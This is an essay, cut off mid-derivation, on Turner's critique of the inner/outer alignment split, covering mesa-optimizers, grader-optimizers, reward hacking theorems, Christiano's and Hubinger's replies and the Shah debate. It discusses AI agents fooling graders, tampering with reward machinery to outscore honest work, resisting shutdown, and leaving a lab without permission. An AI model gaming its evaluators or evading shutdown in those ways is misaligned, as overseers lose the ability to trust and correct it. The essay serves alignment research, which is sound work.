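# Is the Split Between Inner and Outer Alignment Unnatural for Capable Agents?

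## What is claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

Outer alignment and inner alignment are two parts of the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers want. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective and not some other goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and alignment researchers have since used them to plan their work, to think about how future systems might work internally and to classify failures.

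In December 2022, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, published *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, an essay against dividing alignment into inner and outer parts. He argues that capable minds do not form by adopting an external scoring rule as their goal, so a plan that needs a mind to do this works against the way minds form. He called this "anti-natural". How much his criticism covers depends on how the division is defined, and its inventors have defined it in more than one way.

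### Training, and the definitions of 2019 and 2021

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, either a loss (low when the network does well) or a reward (high when it does well), and run a learning algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time to improve it. With weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, the simplest such algorithm repeats one step:

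$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ is a small step size, so each step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. The training signal is the loss or reward computed during training. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

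Once training stops, the policy runs without the training signal. Past rewards have shaped its weights, but the training procedure does not copy the reward function into the network. Hubinger and colleagues based their terms on this difference between what a system is optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. A learning algorithm searches through possible weights, so it is called the base optimizer, and the loss or reward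 it works on is the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective of that search is the mesa-objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described the paper's subject more simply as what happens when someone trains a model and the model is itself doing optimization.

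Training arrives at the mesa-objective because it produced good performance on the training tasks. No programmer writes it, and it may differ from the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

The paper illustrates the inner gap with a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have given exactly the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors or, just as competently, to the red objects, and the training scores don't determine which. Going to the red objects would be what later writers call goal misgeneralization, in which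 an agent that behaved properly in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

Under the 2019 definitions, inner alignment is a problem only for mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues say that a trained network need not be a mesa-optimizer, and they mention preventing mesa-optimizers as a way to avoid the inner problem altogether. In a footnote, they also assume that internal search brings coherent objectives with it, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

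In 2021 Hubinger restated both terms using what he calls a training story. A training story has a training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the model one hopes to get, and a training rationale, which explains why training would produce that model and not another. In this restatement, which Turner quotes, outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss or reward function such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable. Inner alignment is the problem of constructing a training rationale that results in a model that optimizes for that function.

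This requires that the result would be acceptable if a model pursued the loss in earnest, wherever that led. The requirement is stricter than a casual reader of the 2019 paper might suppose, because sensible scores on the training data are not enough to meet it.

Hubinger, who helped coin the two terms, also saw a fault in them. A year before Turner's essay, in a passage that Turner also quotes, he said that "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to assume that alignment must involve choosing a good loss function and aiming for a model that pursues it. He still thought the terms were good for plans that take this approach, but granted that they don't cover the whole alignment problem. Whether the approach itself is any good remained an open question.

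### The two-step plan

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the clearest short statement of that route in an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP (2021). He said that he mostly uses "outer" and "inner" for a two-step strategy. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". Ideally it would capture this exactly, so that one could look at a system's behaviour and judge how good it would be for humans to deploy such a system. The second step is to build a system that has internalized the objective, or that at least does no optimizing beyond pursuing it.

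Filan asked whether this was an objective for the system to adopt or an objective over systems, and Christiano admitted that he was equivocating. The designer first uses the objective to rank whole systems or behaviours, then hopes the system will adopt the same ranking, or some reflection of it, and apply it to its own actions. A ranking of systems is a different kind of thing from a system's own aim. A teacher's marking scheme ranks essays, but a pupil who writes good essays need not have the scheme as an aim. The two-step plan needs the ranking to serve as both. Turner quotes this exchange near the start of his essay and agrees in a footnote that the equivocation reveals a problem.

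Christiano put narrow limits on the plan. He said that often no such decomposition is available, and that in general one cannot point to an outer-alignment part and an inner-alignment part of a system. He also did not expect the eventual solution to come in two pieces to be fitted together. He thought of outer alignment more as a warm-up, an easier special case to start on, whose problems are obviously worth solving. He guessed that there would eventually be a list of solved problems, with no clear way to credit any of them to one side or the other. Turner's essay takes its target from Christiano's words, but Christiano already doubted that this target describes how alignment will get done.

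### Turner's three theses

As Turner summarizes it, the plan is to capture what we want very closely in a loss function, use that loss function to train the AI, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that objective. He has a thesis against each of these three steps, and two terms help in stating them. A grader is any procedure that assigns scores to plans, actions or outcomes. Robust grading is grading that stays correct even when a very capable agent searches for whatever scores highest.

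He objects to the first step, claiming that robust grading is unnecessary and extremely hard. An agent that ultimately aims for a high score has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, and he thinks a sufficiently capable agent will find them. He suspects that building a grader with no such errors is harder than the entire actual alignment problem.

Next, he denies that the loss has to represent what the designers want. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes the statue without having to look like it.

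His remaining thesis is that inner alignment to a grader is unnecessary, very hard and anti-natural. By this he means complete and exclusive alignment, where a system cares about the grader's output and nothing else. He expects AI systems to end up with many values, as people do, and doesn't think all of those values need to match ours as long as the system cares about people strongly enough.

The theses depend on one another less than they appear to in the essay. Someone could accept that a loss is only a chisel and still think that, in practice, the best chisel is a reward that scores good outcomes as accurately as possible. The claims about graders and about inner alignment are also in some tension. The agent that searches for a grader's errors is the perfectly inner-aligned one. If such agents hardly ever arise, there is less need for robust grading, as Turner argues, but also less of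 the danger he describes in training on imperfect graders.

His paraphrase is also somewhat stronger than the original. Christiano had said "well enough", and when he commented on a draft he clarified that the reward only has to correlate with an action's value to humans, on the states the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two will differ. This is a weaker demand than capturing that value exactly, but it is still hard to meet if the agent is much better at prediction than the people who wrote the reward.

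Turner says he is not criticizing all versions of the division equally, and he goes through several in an appendix. One of them, a definition that Hubinger gave him privately, requires only a model that has the same goal the reward function describes. If the reward is for getting gold coins, the aim is an agent that cares about gold coins for their own sake. To test this definition, Turner imagines watching an AI through one-way glass as it runs mazes, and pressing a reward button when it appears to touch the coin at the end. A convincing fake display in the window could fool him, so the grading is not robust. But if the training produces an agent that reliably goes for gold coins, it satisfies the definition, and the possibility of a fake display does no harm because the agent is not trying to make him press the button.

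Turner objects much less to this version, and even finds it compatible with some stories told in shard theory, his own account of values as many learned influences on decisions. The remaining disagreement is practical. In the dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger accepted as a reasonable representation of his views, Hubinger replies that real training would probably need more reward data to rule out an agent that also goes for silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception. Better grading may therefore matter even to someone who never wants the agent to care about grades.

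Turner is more critical of an older definition by Hubinger, under which an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. He doubts that this definition has a clear meaning in reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the policy does. For example, a person who likes candy and decides never to see a dentist will collect no experience of dental visits.

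He also makes an exception for some tasks. In chess, the whole board is visible and a program can check who has won, so he is content to reward winning and leave the rest to the algorithm. His argument is about agents that act in the open world on goals no program can check.

### "Anti-natural", and the phrase about cognitive work

The phrase "anti-natural", which gives the dispute its usual wording, comes late in Turner's essay, in a dialogue with an imagined defender of outer alignment. The defender suggests that the outer objective could get smarter along with the agent, so that the agent never outclasses the grader. Turner answers that this requires an unrealistic invariant, since at every stage the objective would have to properly grade every plan the agent is smart enough to consider. He repeats that the strategy needlessly forces the chisel to look like the statue, and adds that it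 seems "anti-natural as a way of getting cognitive work out of an agent".

In context, the remark is about one proposal, which is to use a grader that improves along with the agent for aims such as protecting humanity or doing alignment research. But Turner introduces the remark with a shorthand that calls inner/outer as a whole anti-natural, so the broader reading is his too. He is more careful in the essay's section headings, which call outer alignment "unnatural" and reserve "anti-natural", which he treats as the stronger word, for inner alignment. Something unnatural goes against the usual tendency, while something anti-natural is hard to produce because it conflicts with how capable minds form or work.

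Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already applied the word to corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. He reasoned that almost any detailed way of thinking about consequences leads away from deference, because an agent that has been shut down cannot achieve its goal. People still contest that use. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a later post, argues that the word does not apply to a minimal version of corrigibility.

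Yudkowsky thinks the pressure comes from capable reasoning itself and may appear only at high levels of intelligence, while Turner thinks it comes mainly from learning, from what a stream of rewards tends to produce. They also disagree about which minds are natural. Yudkowsky contrasted deference with a simple utility function (a single formula that scores outcomes), which he did not consider anti-natural. Turner thinks that an agent with a single overriding value, such as producing diamonds, is anti-natural as well. Since there is no agreed theory of what makes a mind "anti-natural", each use of the word needs its own evidence.

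Turner gives four grounds for applying it to inner alignment, all in one sentence of the essay:

- Nobody has ever seen it happen. His main evidence is people, who have reward circuitry in their brains and do not, he argues, live to maximize its output.
- Nobody knows how to make it happen. He complains that he has never read a detailed account of what goes on inside an inner-aligned agent, only phrases to the effect that it cares about the outer objective.
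- There are reasons to expect that it will not happen. Learned values tend to be tied to particular contexts, and an agent may come to value for its own sake something that it first sought as a means. He put 80% on its being very hard to train an agent that settles into maximizing only a quantity of the kind people usually propose, such as the number of diamonds or the reward signal.
- Nobody needs it to happen.

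These claims do not all support the same conclusion. If nobody needs inner alignment, that is a good reason not to aim at it, but it has no bearing on whether inner alignment is natural, since many things are easy to produce but useless. Our ignorance of how to produce it is also weak evidence, because we don't know how to produce the alternative either. Turner describes the bottleneck in alignment as our poor understanding of how to develop good values in a network by any means. The case that inner alignment is unnatural depends mainly on the claim that it has never been observed and on the reasons for expecting it not to arise. Both are empirical, and both could turn out differently for trained networks than for people.

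### Three things the split might be

Arguments over the division often run together three different uses of it, and evidence against one need not touch the others.

The split can be a plan for building AI, in which people find a good enough objective and then make the system adopt it. Christiano uses it this way, and Hubinger's restatement makes this usage explicit. The plan fails if people cannot write graders that hold up under optimization pressure, or if training cannot produce a system that adopts them, and it loses its appeal if another approach requires less. Whether minds tend to form this way without help is relevant to how difficult the plan is, but does not settle whether it is a good plan. Turner's imagined opponent points out that nobody builds planes with flapping wings, and is right to that extent, since engineers make many things that never arise on their own.

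The claim that the split is unnatural can also be about how capable agents work inside. In the 2019 picture, a mesa-optimizer runs one search for one explicit objective, so it makes sense to ask whether that objective matches the one it was trained on. Christiano and Turner, the two people most involved in the later argument, don't expect AI systems to look like that. Christiano told AXRP that he imagines a "very fragmented, crazy mind", a network in which many parts could pass for beliefs and many parts could pass for optimizing. Turner expects a collection of shards, which are learned influences that are each active in some contexts and not in others. If they are right, such a system has no definite objective in its early stages, and perhaps none later either. Researchers can partly check this by looking inside networks.

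Finally, the split can be a way to classify failures. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) draw the line without using the words "outer" and "inner". In specification gaming, the system exploits a flaw in the specification its designers wrote. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns to pursue something else even though the specification was correct. A classification like this requires people to agree on which failures belong in which category, which is harder than it sounds. It doesn't require the system to have a single internal objective, or anyone to commit to the two-step plan.

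*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes an AI built for a narrow question-answering task that kidnaps people to do better at it. One could blame the reward function for not ruling out kidnapping. One could also blame the training process for not keeping the AI to its task, on the grounds that nobody should have to rule out kidnapping for such a narrow system. The post proposes deciding beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. That works, but it makes the boundary between inner and outer misalignment partly a matter of convention.

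The classification is also the hardest of the three to do without. Turner uses it even while arguing against the division, when he calls human values inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward circuitry. He explains in a footnote that he no longer thinks in those terms and uses them only to communicate.

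## The argument that agents should not pursue evaluations

Suppose the two-step plan succeeds. The designers want an AI that makes diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds any proposed plan will produce. They then train an agent that sincerely tries to get the highest score from that grader. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that the agent would still care about its score rather than about diamonds. It would make diamonds only until it thought of a better way to raise its score.

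He calls such an agent a grader-optimizer, meaning that its main or only aim is to maximize a grader's output. An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded five plans, but he wants to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only aim were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun, whether or not he then had any. The grader also doesn't have to physically exist. "How highly would Albert Einstein rate this plan?" defines a grader, and an agent could devote itself to finding plans that would rate highly even though Einstein is dead.

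### From scores to an adversary

Turner's companion essays explain the argument with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, her son cares about working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The two boys act alike at first. Because the second boy cares about evaluations, he studies his mother's judgment and notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve time near the teacher. He starts to work a little less and spend a little more time around the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a string of scribbles on a blackboard that makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million, where she usually gives eight or nine. The first boy would have no reason to write the scribbles,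 because writing them isn't hard work.

The same reasoning applies to the diamond agent. If it wants a high score, it values an accurately rated plan and an overrated plan with the same score equally, and it prefers a wildly overrated plan to both. A capable agent therefore looks for overrated plans, so the designers need a grader robust enough to judge even plans that the agent designed to fool it.

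Turner doubts that anyone will build such a grader. He is 95% confident that outer objectives have adversarial inputs, meaning plans that score highly for reasons unrelated to what the designers wanted to measure. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans, which is too many to check. Many questions about the real world also lack a test as clear as the one that decides a chess game. Making the grader smarter reassures him only slightly, since he put about 90% on designers failing to secure a grader even if it is reasonably smarter than the agent. The common claim that judging a plan is easier than inventing one assumes that the agent isn't studying the grader.

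He also thinks the design is foolish even if it could be made to work, because one part of the system works to fool the grader while the designers work to stop it. He compares this to creating a superintelligent sociopath who only cares about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. It would be simpler to create something that cares about diamonds.

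Turner disagrees with the reply that "high estimates of diamonds" is just a slightly wrong goal, like every other goal we will give an AI. He asks us to imagine two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds, while an AI that aims at high evaluations of diamonds would not. This is an unproven intuition about extreme cases, but it does point to a real difference. However thoroughly an AI searches for pink diamonds, it still ends up with diamonds, but a very thorough search for high estimates may end with a broken estimator.

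Turner also points out that nobody knows how to write an objective that a powerful agent could safely maximize, whether for making diamonds, protecting people or even duplicating one strawberry. Simple goals have proved no easier than complicated ones, so he concludes that the difficulty comes from the grading. But the evidence for this comes mostly from thought experiments about agents with an almost unlimited ability to search, so it is weak evidence about agents that search less.

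There is also a simple exception, which a reader of the companion essays pointed out. A grader could give 1 to a single exact plan for sitting in a chair and chewing bubble gum, and 0 to everything else, and no clever plan would fool it. Turner accepted this and restricted his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. Those are the plans people would want a very capable AI for, so the exception does little to weaken his claim.

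### How much the agent searches

A small calculation shows why the amount of searching matters. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 fools the grader, and that any plan that fools it outscores every honest plan. An agent draws $n$ plans at random, grades them all and carries out the one with the highest score. The probability that it meets at least one fooling plan, and so acts on one, is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

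This probability is about 1% with 100 plans, 63% with 10,000, and 99.995% with 100,000. The same grader, which judges 99.99% of plans correctly, is therefore reliable enough to use with 100 plans but nearly worthless with 100,000.

The example's numbers are invented, and its assumptions err in both directions. Random draws understate the danger from an agent that understands the grader, since it can go straight to the grader's weak points. Assuming that every fooling plan wins overstates it, because that requires enormous grading errors. If many equally good plans instead get scores with normally distributed errors, the top-scoring plan out of 100 is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-scoring plan out of 10,000 by about 3.9. Searching a hundred times as many plans therefore increases the error by only about half. The tendency of the top-scoring option to be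 overrated is called the optimizer's curse. Whether it is a nuisance or a catastrophe depends on whether the grader makes rare, very large errors, and Turner thinks that both human and learned graders do.

An agent that doesn't search for high scores usually considers few plans, so it is less likely to encounter one that fools its evaluation. On the same assumptions, someone choosing among three research projects would have about a 0.03% chance of encountering such a plan. They may still choose badly, for instance because they were grumpy when they considered one of the projects, but Turner doesn't expect a mistake like that to kill anyone.

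Such an agent also has a reason not to search for the plan that most strongly activates its diamond-detector. If it wants diamonds and can predict roughly where its own thinking will lead, it can foresee that this search would turn up something other than diamonds, so it works on better ways to synthesize diamonds instead. Turner's argument here relies on the agent being reflective, able to think about what to think about next, and he says he has no satisfactory program for such an agent.

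A weaker search can also protect an agent that does pursue high scores. One such method, quantilizing, picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of plans, such as the top 1%. On the same assumptions, fooling plans make up a hundredth of that group, so the agent will pick one only 1% of the time. Turner asks which set of plans the agent should draw from, and whether any cut-off would leave mostly plans that produce many real diamonds. He also worries that an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold might accept a plan to build a hostile superintelligence. Both doubts are reasonable for very ambitious tasks. For modest tasks, where a fair share of ordinary plans would succeed, a limited search may be enough to make an imperfect grader usable.

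### When one reward can stand in for another

Turner gives no proof that graders must contain exploitable errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a related result about rewards in reinforcement learning. They wanted to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which the two rewards disagree about which is better:

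$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$'s expected total reward under the first reward function, with later rewards discounted. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy score can never lower the true score.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot gets a reward for the attic and the bedroom but not for the kitchen. If it either cleans a room or doesn't, with no element of chance, this proxy reward is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that ignores small differences in value between rooms can also be hackable, depending on those values. If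 the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, than for cleaning the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that can follow any policy, including partly random ones. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. An unhackable proxy is therefore either as good as the true reward or useless. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered.

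The robot example shows that a safe proxy can become unsafe when the robot is allowed to act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has an expected score of 0.5 on both the owner's reward and the proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders, which never happened when the robot had to either clean a room or leave it.

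The general reason is that expected reward is linear. It equals the sum, over all states $s$ and actions $a$, of the reward $R(s,a)$ times the discounted number of times $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ that the policy takes that action in that state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Small changes to a randomized policy can shift these visit counts in every feasible direction. If two linear functions both vary and do not always rise and fall together, some direction raises one and lowers the other. A policy change in that direction improves the proxy score and harms the true one. The argument fails for a finite list of policies, because the list may contain no two policies that differ in that direction. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions, though that pair need not include the reward the designers care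 about.

The theorem supports Turner's view that correct grading everywhere is too much to ask, but it doesn't show that optimizing a proxy will end badly. It shows that the proxy rewards some change to a worse policy, but leaves open whether training would ever make that change and whether the policy that scores highest on the proxy is a bad one. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier result that a reward function can in principle make any desired behaviour optimal. They also cite experiments with hand-built proxies in which optimization led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, and they call their own definition conservative.

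Their recommendation is still close to Turner's. They suggest that people should perhaps treat learned reward functions as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimize.

### Scores that a machine has to compute

An appendix to Turner's essay argues that no physically computed score is safe to maximize. Suppose designers build a procedure that prints high numbers only when good things are happening. It still has to run on a physical machine, which an agent that can affect the world can also affect. The agent can alter the output to get a larger number than the machine would print in any good world. Any search for the largest possible number therefore ends in tampering, or in something that produces an even higher number and has equally little to do with what people wanted.

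The machine could be made to print very low numbers when it detects tampering. Turner replies that this wouldn't deter an agent that adds up its score over a long future, because the penalties last only until the tampering succeeds. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,000 points. An agent that tampers loses 1,000 points on each of the first ten steps, then sets the output to 100 for the remaining 990, and finishes with 89,000.

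The example also shows that the argument works only if the agent cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present and would survive being caught. If its operators can switch it off within those ten steps, tampering is a bad plan.

The agent must also care about the number the machine prints, which is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function could in principle prevent all tampering, as long as the description of the world's state includes the effects of tampering. This doesn't contradict Turner, because their reward function is a mathematical function of the true state of the world, and an agent that cared about that function would gain nothing from a false printout. So the argument about physical scores rules out a literal version of outer alignment that few people defend. Turner's main argument is broader and doesn't depend on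 tampering. An agent that cares about the verdict of an imaginary Einstein can't tamper with his brain, but it can look for a plan that he would misjudge.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano's weaker demand was only that, on states the agent can reach, it can't predict where the reward departs from an action's value to people. A little algebra shows why this would be sufficient. Write the reward as $r = u + e$, where $u$ is the value to people and $e$ is the error. An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the action $a$ with the highest

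$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid a] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid a]$$

where the expectations use everything the agent knows. If it expects the same error whatever it does, the last term is a constant, and the agent picks the action that it expects to be best for people. The grader can make many mistakes, even huge ones, provided the agent has no idea which actions would trigger them.

This defeats the claim that the designers need a grader that is right about every conceivable plan, since plans the agent can't carry out and errors it can't foresee no longer matter. But the condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves, because a more powerful agent can reach more states and a more knowledgeable one can foresee more errors.

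How well the reply works also depends on when the agent sees its score. If the agent sees it only after acting, an unforeseen error can't influence its choice. But if the agent can run the grader on thousands of plans beforehand, as in the calculation above, it can exploit errors without understanding them by picking the plan with the highest score, and an abnormally high score is itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

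*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a formal definition that is similar in spirit. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the base policy is typical human driving. Optimizing the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy $\pi$ earns less true reward $R$ than the base policy did:

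$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

This is much more forgiving than the standard in the theorem. A policy can sometimes exploit the proxy, as long as commuters end up no worse off than with human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that, under its assumptions, the reward functions it studies are not hackable in this sense. So the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues comes partly from the strictness of their standard. But correlation on the base policy's states is not a guarantee, because a stronger optimizer may reach states the base policy never visited. Christiano's condition covers those states too, which makes it difficult to check in advance.

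Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating a decision to an AI. For many decisions the answer will depend on the stakes and on who would otherwise decide, and a grader can be worth using even when it is far from robust in Turner's sense.

### Hubinger's reply and the gold coin

Hubinger's looser definition conflicts with an earlier step of the argument, that an inner-aligned agent has to care about a grader. Under his definition, a reward for getting gold coins should lead to an agent that wants gold coins.

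In the gold-coin maze, several goals would have earned the same rewards from the person behind the one-way glass. The AI might want gold coins, any metal disk, anything yellow, or for the person to press the reward button. The designer can rule out some of these goals with more mazes, by putting a silver coin in one corridor and a yellow ball in another and withholding the reward when the AI goes to either. The person only needs to see correctly in the mazes that the AI actually runs.

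The goal of getting the button pressed is harder to rule out. It leads to the same behaviour as wanting gold coins except when the person makes a mistake, and then the button-seeking behaviour gets rewarded. Running more mazes with the same person behind the glass doesn't help. The designer needs someone who would notice a fake display in the window, or some other way to influence which goal the AI learns. Mistakes like this do happen. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that tricked the model scoring it by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. This is why Hubinger, in Turner's dialogue, still wants people to worry about adversarial inputs in practice.

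Turner has his own reservation about the looser definition. If the reward has to look like a description of getting gold coins, the designer can't freely choose a different reward that would teach the goal better. The designer then has to rely mainly on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others) to get the right goal.

In his reply, Hubinger shows that an "inner-aligned" agent need not care only about scores, but he does so by accepting most of what Turner recommends. Both now want an agent that cares about the coin and not the grade, and they disagree about how good the grading must be to produce one. Hubinger successfully defends the terms "outer" and "inner", but he does not refute Turner's objection to grader-optimizers.

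Another version in Turner's appendix sets a high standard for grading without making the agent care about grades. Daniel Ziegler, an alignment researcher, wants to guarantee that people can evaluate every training situation the AI can understand, and that the deployed AI would avoid catastrophic decisions in every possible situation. Turner thinks both requirements are too strong. He cares most about grading in early and middle training, while the AI's values are still forming, and he doubts that any human has ever lived who would behave adequately in every possible situation.

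Turner adds that pursuing robustness could do harm. Trainers might construct situations in which an AI that already cares about people would leave the lab without permission, because it believes that someone outside is dying and that asking first would take too long. Penalizing the AI for leaving would then make it less inclined to help dying people. Turner offers this as a mostly theoretical worry, not as a reason to give up such training.

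### An agent that wants diamonds still has to judge plans

The replies above don't address Turner's alternative. In long exchanges under the companion essays, Rohin Shah, who led the 2022 work on goal misgeneralization, questioned whether it is any safer. He argued that every alignment proposal uses information from people about what is good to influence which plans the AI selects. If this goes wrong, the AI selects very effectively for something slightly different. That can happen because a grader-optimizer tricks its evaluator, or because an agent with values of its own has values other than the intended ones. Shah complained that Turner had described the first risk in detail and left out the second.

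In his example of the mother and her son, she might try to teach him to value hard work but instead teach him to value doing challenging things. The son might then enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who reward an AI for making diamonds might mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds and teach it to want pictures. Or the AI might learn to want pretty, transparent rocks, and eventually cover the universe with clear quartz.

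Turner answered that values can be imperfect without disaster. For example, one pupil cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both do well at school. He also described someone's love of candy as thousands of small influences on what they do, and said they would still love candy if a few of those disappeared. This is plausible for influences that are missing or weak, but it doesn't answer Shah's case, in which the agent has a strong influence toward quartz and, being capable, will pursue quartz well.

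Shah also doubted that an agent that truly wants diamonds would never work against its own evaluator. Suppose it runs fleets of diamond factories and thinks of a process that saves energy but adds some impurities. At that scale, even a gain of 0.001% is large, so the agent has good reason to ask how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Its search for efficiency keeps leading it to the edges of its concept of a diamond. The agent would see this as careful engineering, but the people who built it might see the result and conclude that it had found a loophole. Another commenter made the point more generally, saying that the programmer's idea of a diamond can differ from the AI's just as it can from the grader's, and that this conflict is easy to overlook only because the scenario no longer includes the programmer.

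The disagreement became most precise over a short program that Turner wrote in one of the companion essays to illustrate an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five possible changes to the plan, predicts their consequences, keeps a change if the result scores higher on the agent's diamond value, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah said this looked like exactly the kind of agent Turner had been warning about.

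Turner replied that the program would become a grader-optimizer only if it judged each plan by what the diamond grader would output, instead of by how many diamonds the plan leads to. He expected this change to affect which plans the agent comes up with, as well as which one it chooses. An agent that training had rewarded for high grader outputs would have learned to come up with plans such as studying how the grader works, while an agent rewarded for diamonds would not. But he admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly how to distinguish the two kinds of agent, and that none of his attempts at a general definition was sufficient.

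Shah's objection refutes the suggestion that the need for accuracy disappears once the agent cares about diamonds directly, but it doesn't make grader-optimizers attractive. Another participant in the discussion argued that any design can end up with a different goal from the one its builders intended, and that a grader-optimizer also wants to fool its grader even when everything has gone to plan. Shah answered that two problems aren't always worse than one, since it depends on how big they are. An agent that seeks the approval of a careful and well-informed overseer could turn out better than one that wholeheartedly wants quartz instead of diamonds. Thought experiments about diamonds can't settle which of these two kinds of training outcome is better.

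Some commenters also expected the escape to be temporary. One imagined the hard-working boy moved to a tropical island for remote schooling, with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. The habits that made him work at school no longer apply. To keep working, he has to recognize that he values hard work and deliberately pursue it. The commenter thought that highly capable, reflective agents would do this with all their values, and that errors would become dangerous again once the agents were maximizing an explicit summary of what they care about. Turner expected smart agents to plan, but not by maximizing a crisp formula over every possible plan.

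The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. Shah thought it fairly likely that the AI systems people build and align in the near to medium term will have direct goals of the sort Turner wants. He would still work on ways to help people judge what an AI is doing, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Designers who want an AI to value diamonds need to know which of its actions really produced diamonds and to notice if it has started to prefer quartz.

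## What a training signal does to a network

How good the feedback has to be depends on what training does with it. Turner thinks a loss or reward chisels computations into a network and need not describe the goal the network ends up with. He argued this about rewards in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), some months before his essay on inner and outer alignment. In a note added in 2023, he limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which a system learns which actions to take without a separate component that predicts their consequences. These methods include PPO, which developers have often used to train language models. Their update rule is short enough to derive in full, so one can check how much of Turner's view follows from the mathematics and how much is a guess about what networks tend to learn.

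### The policy gradient

A policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. One run of the policy, called an episode, leaves a record $\tau$ of states and actions, and the reward function assigns that record a total reward $R(\tau)$, the return. Training tries to raise the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

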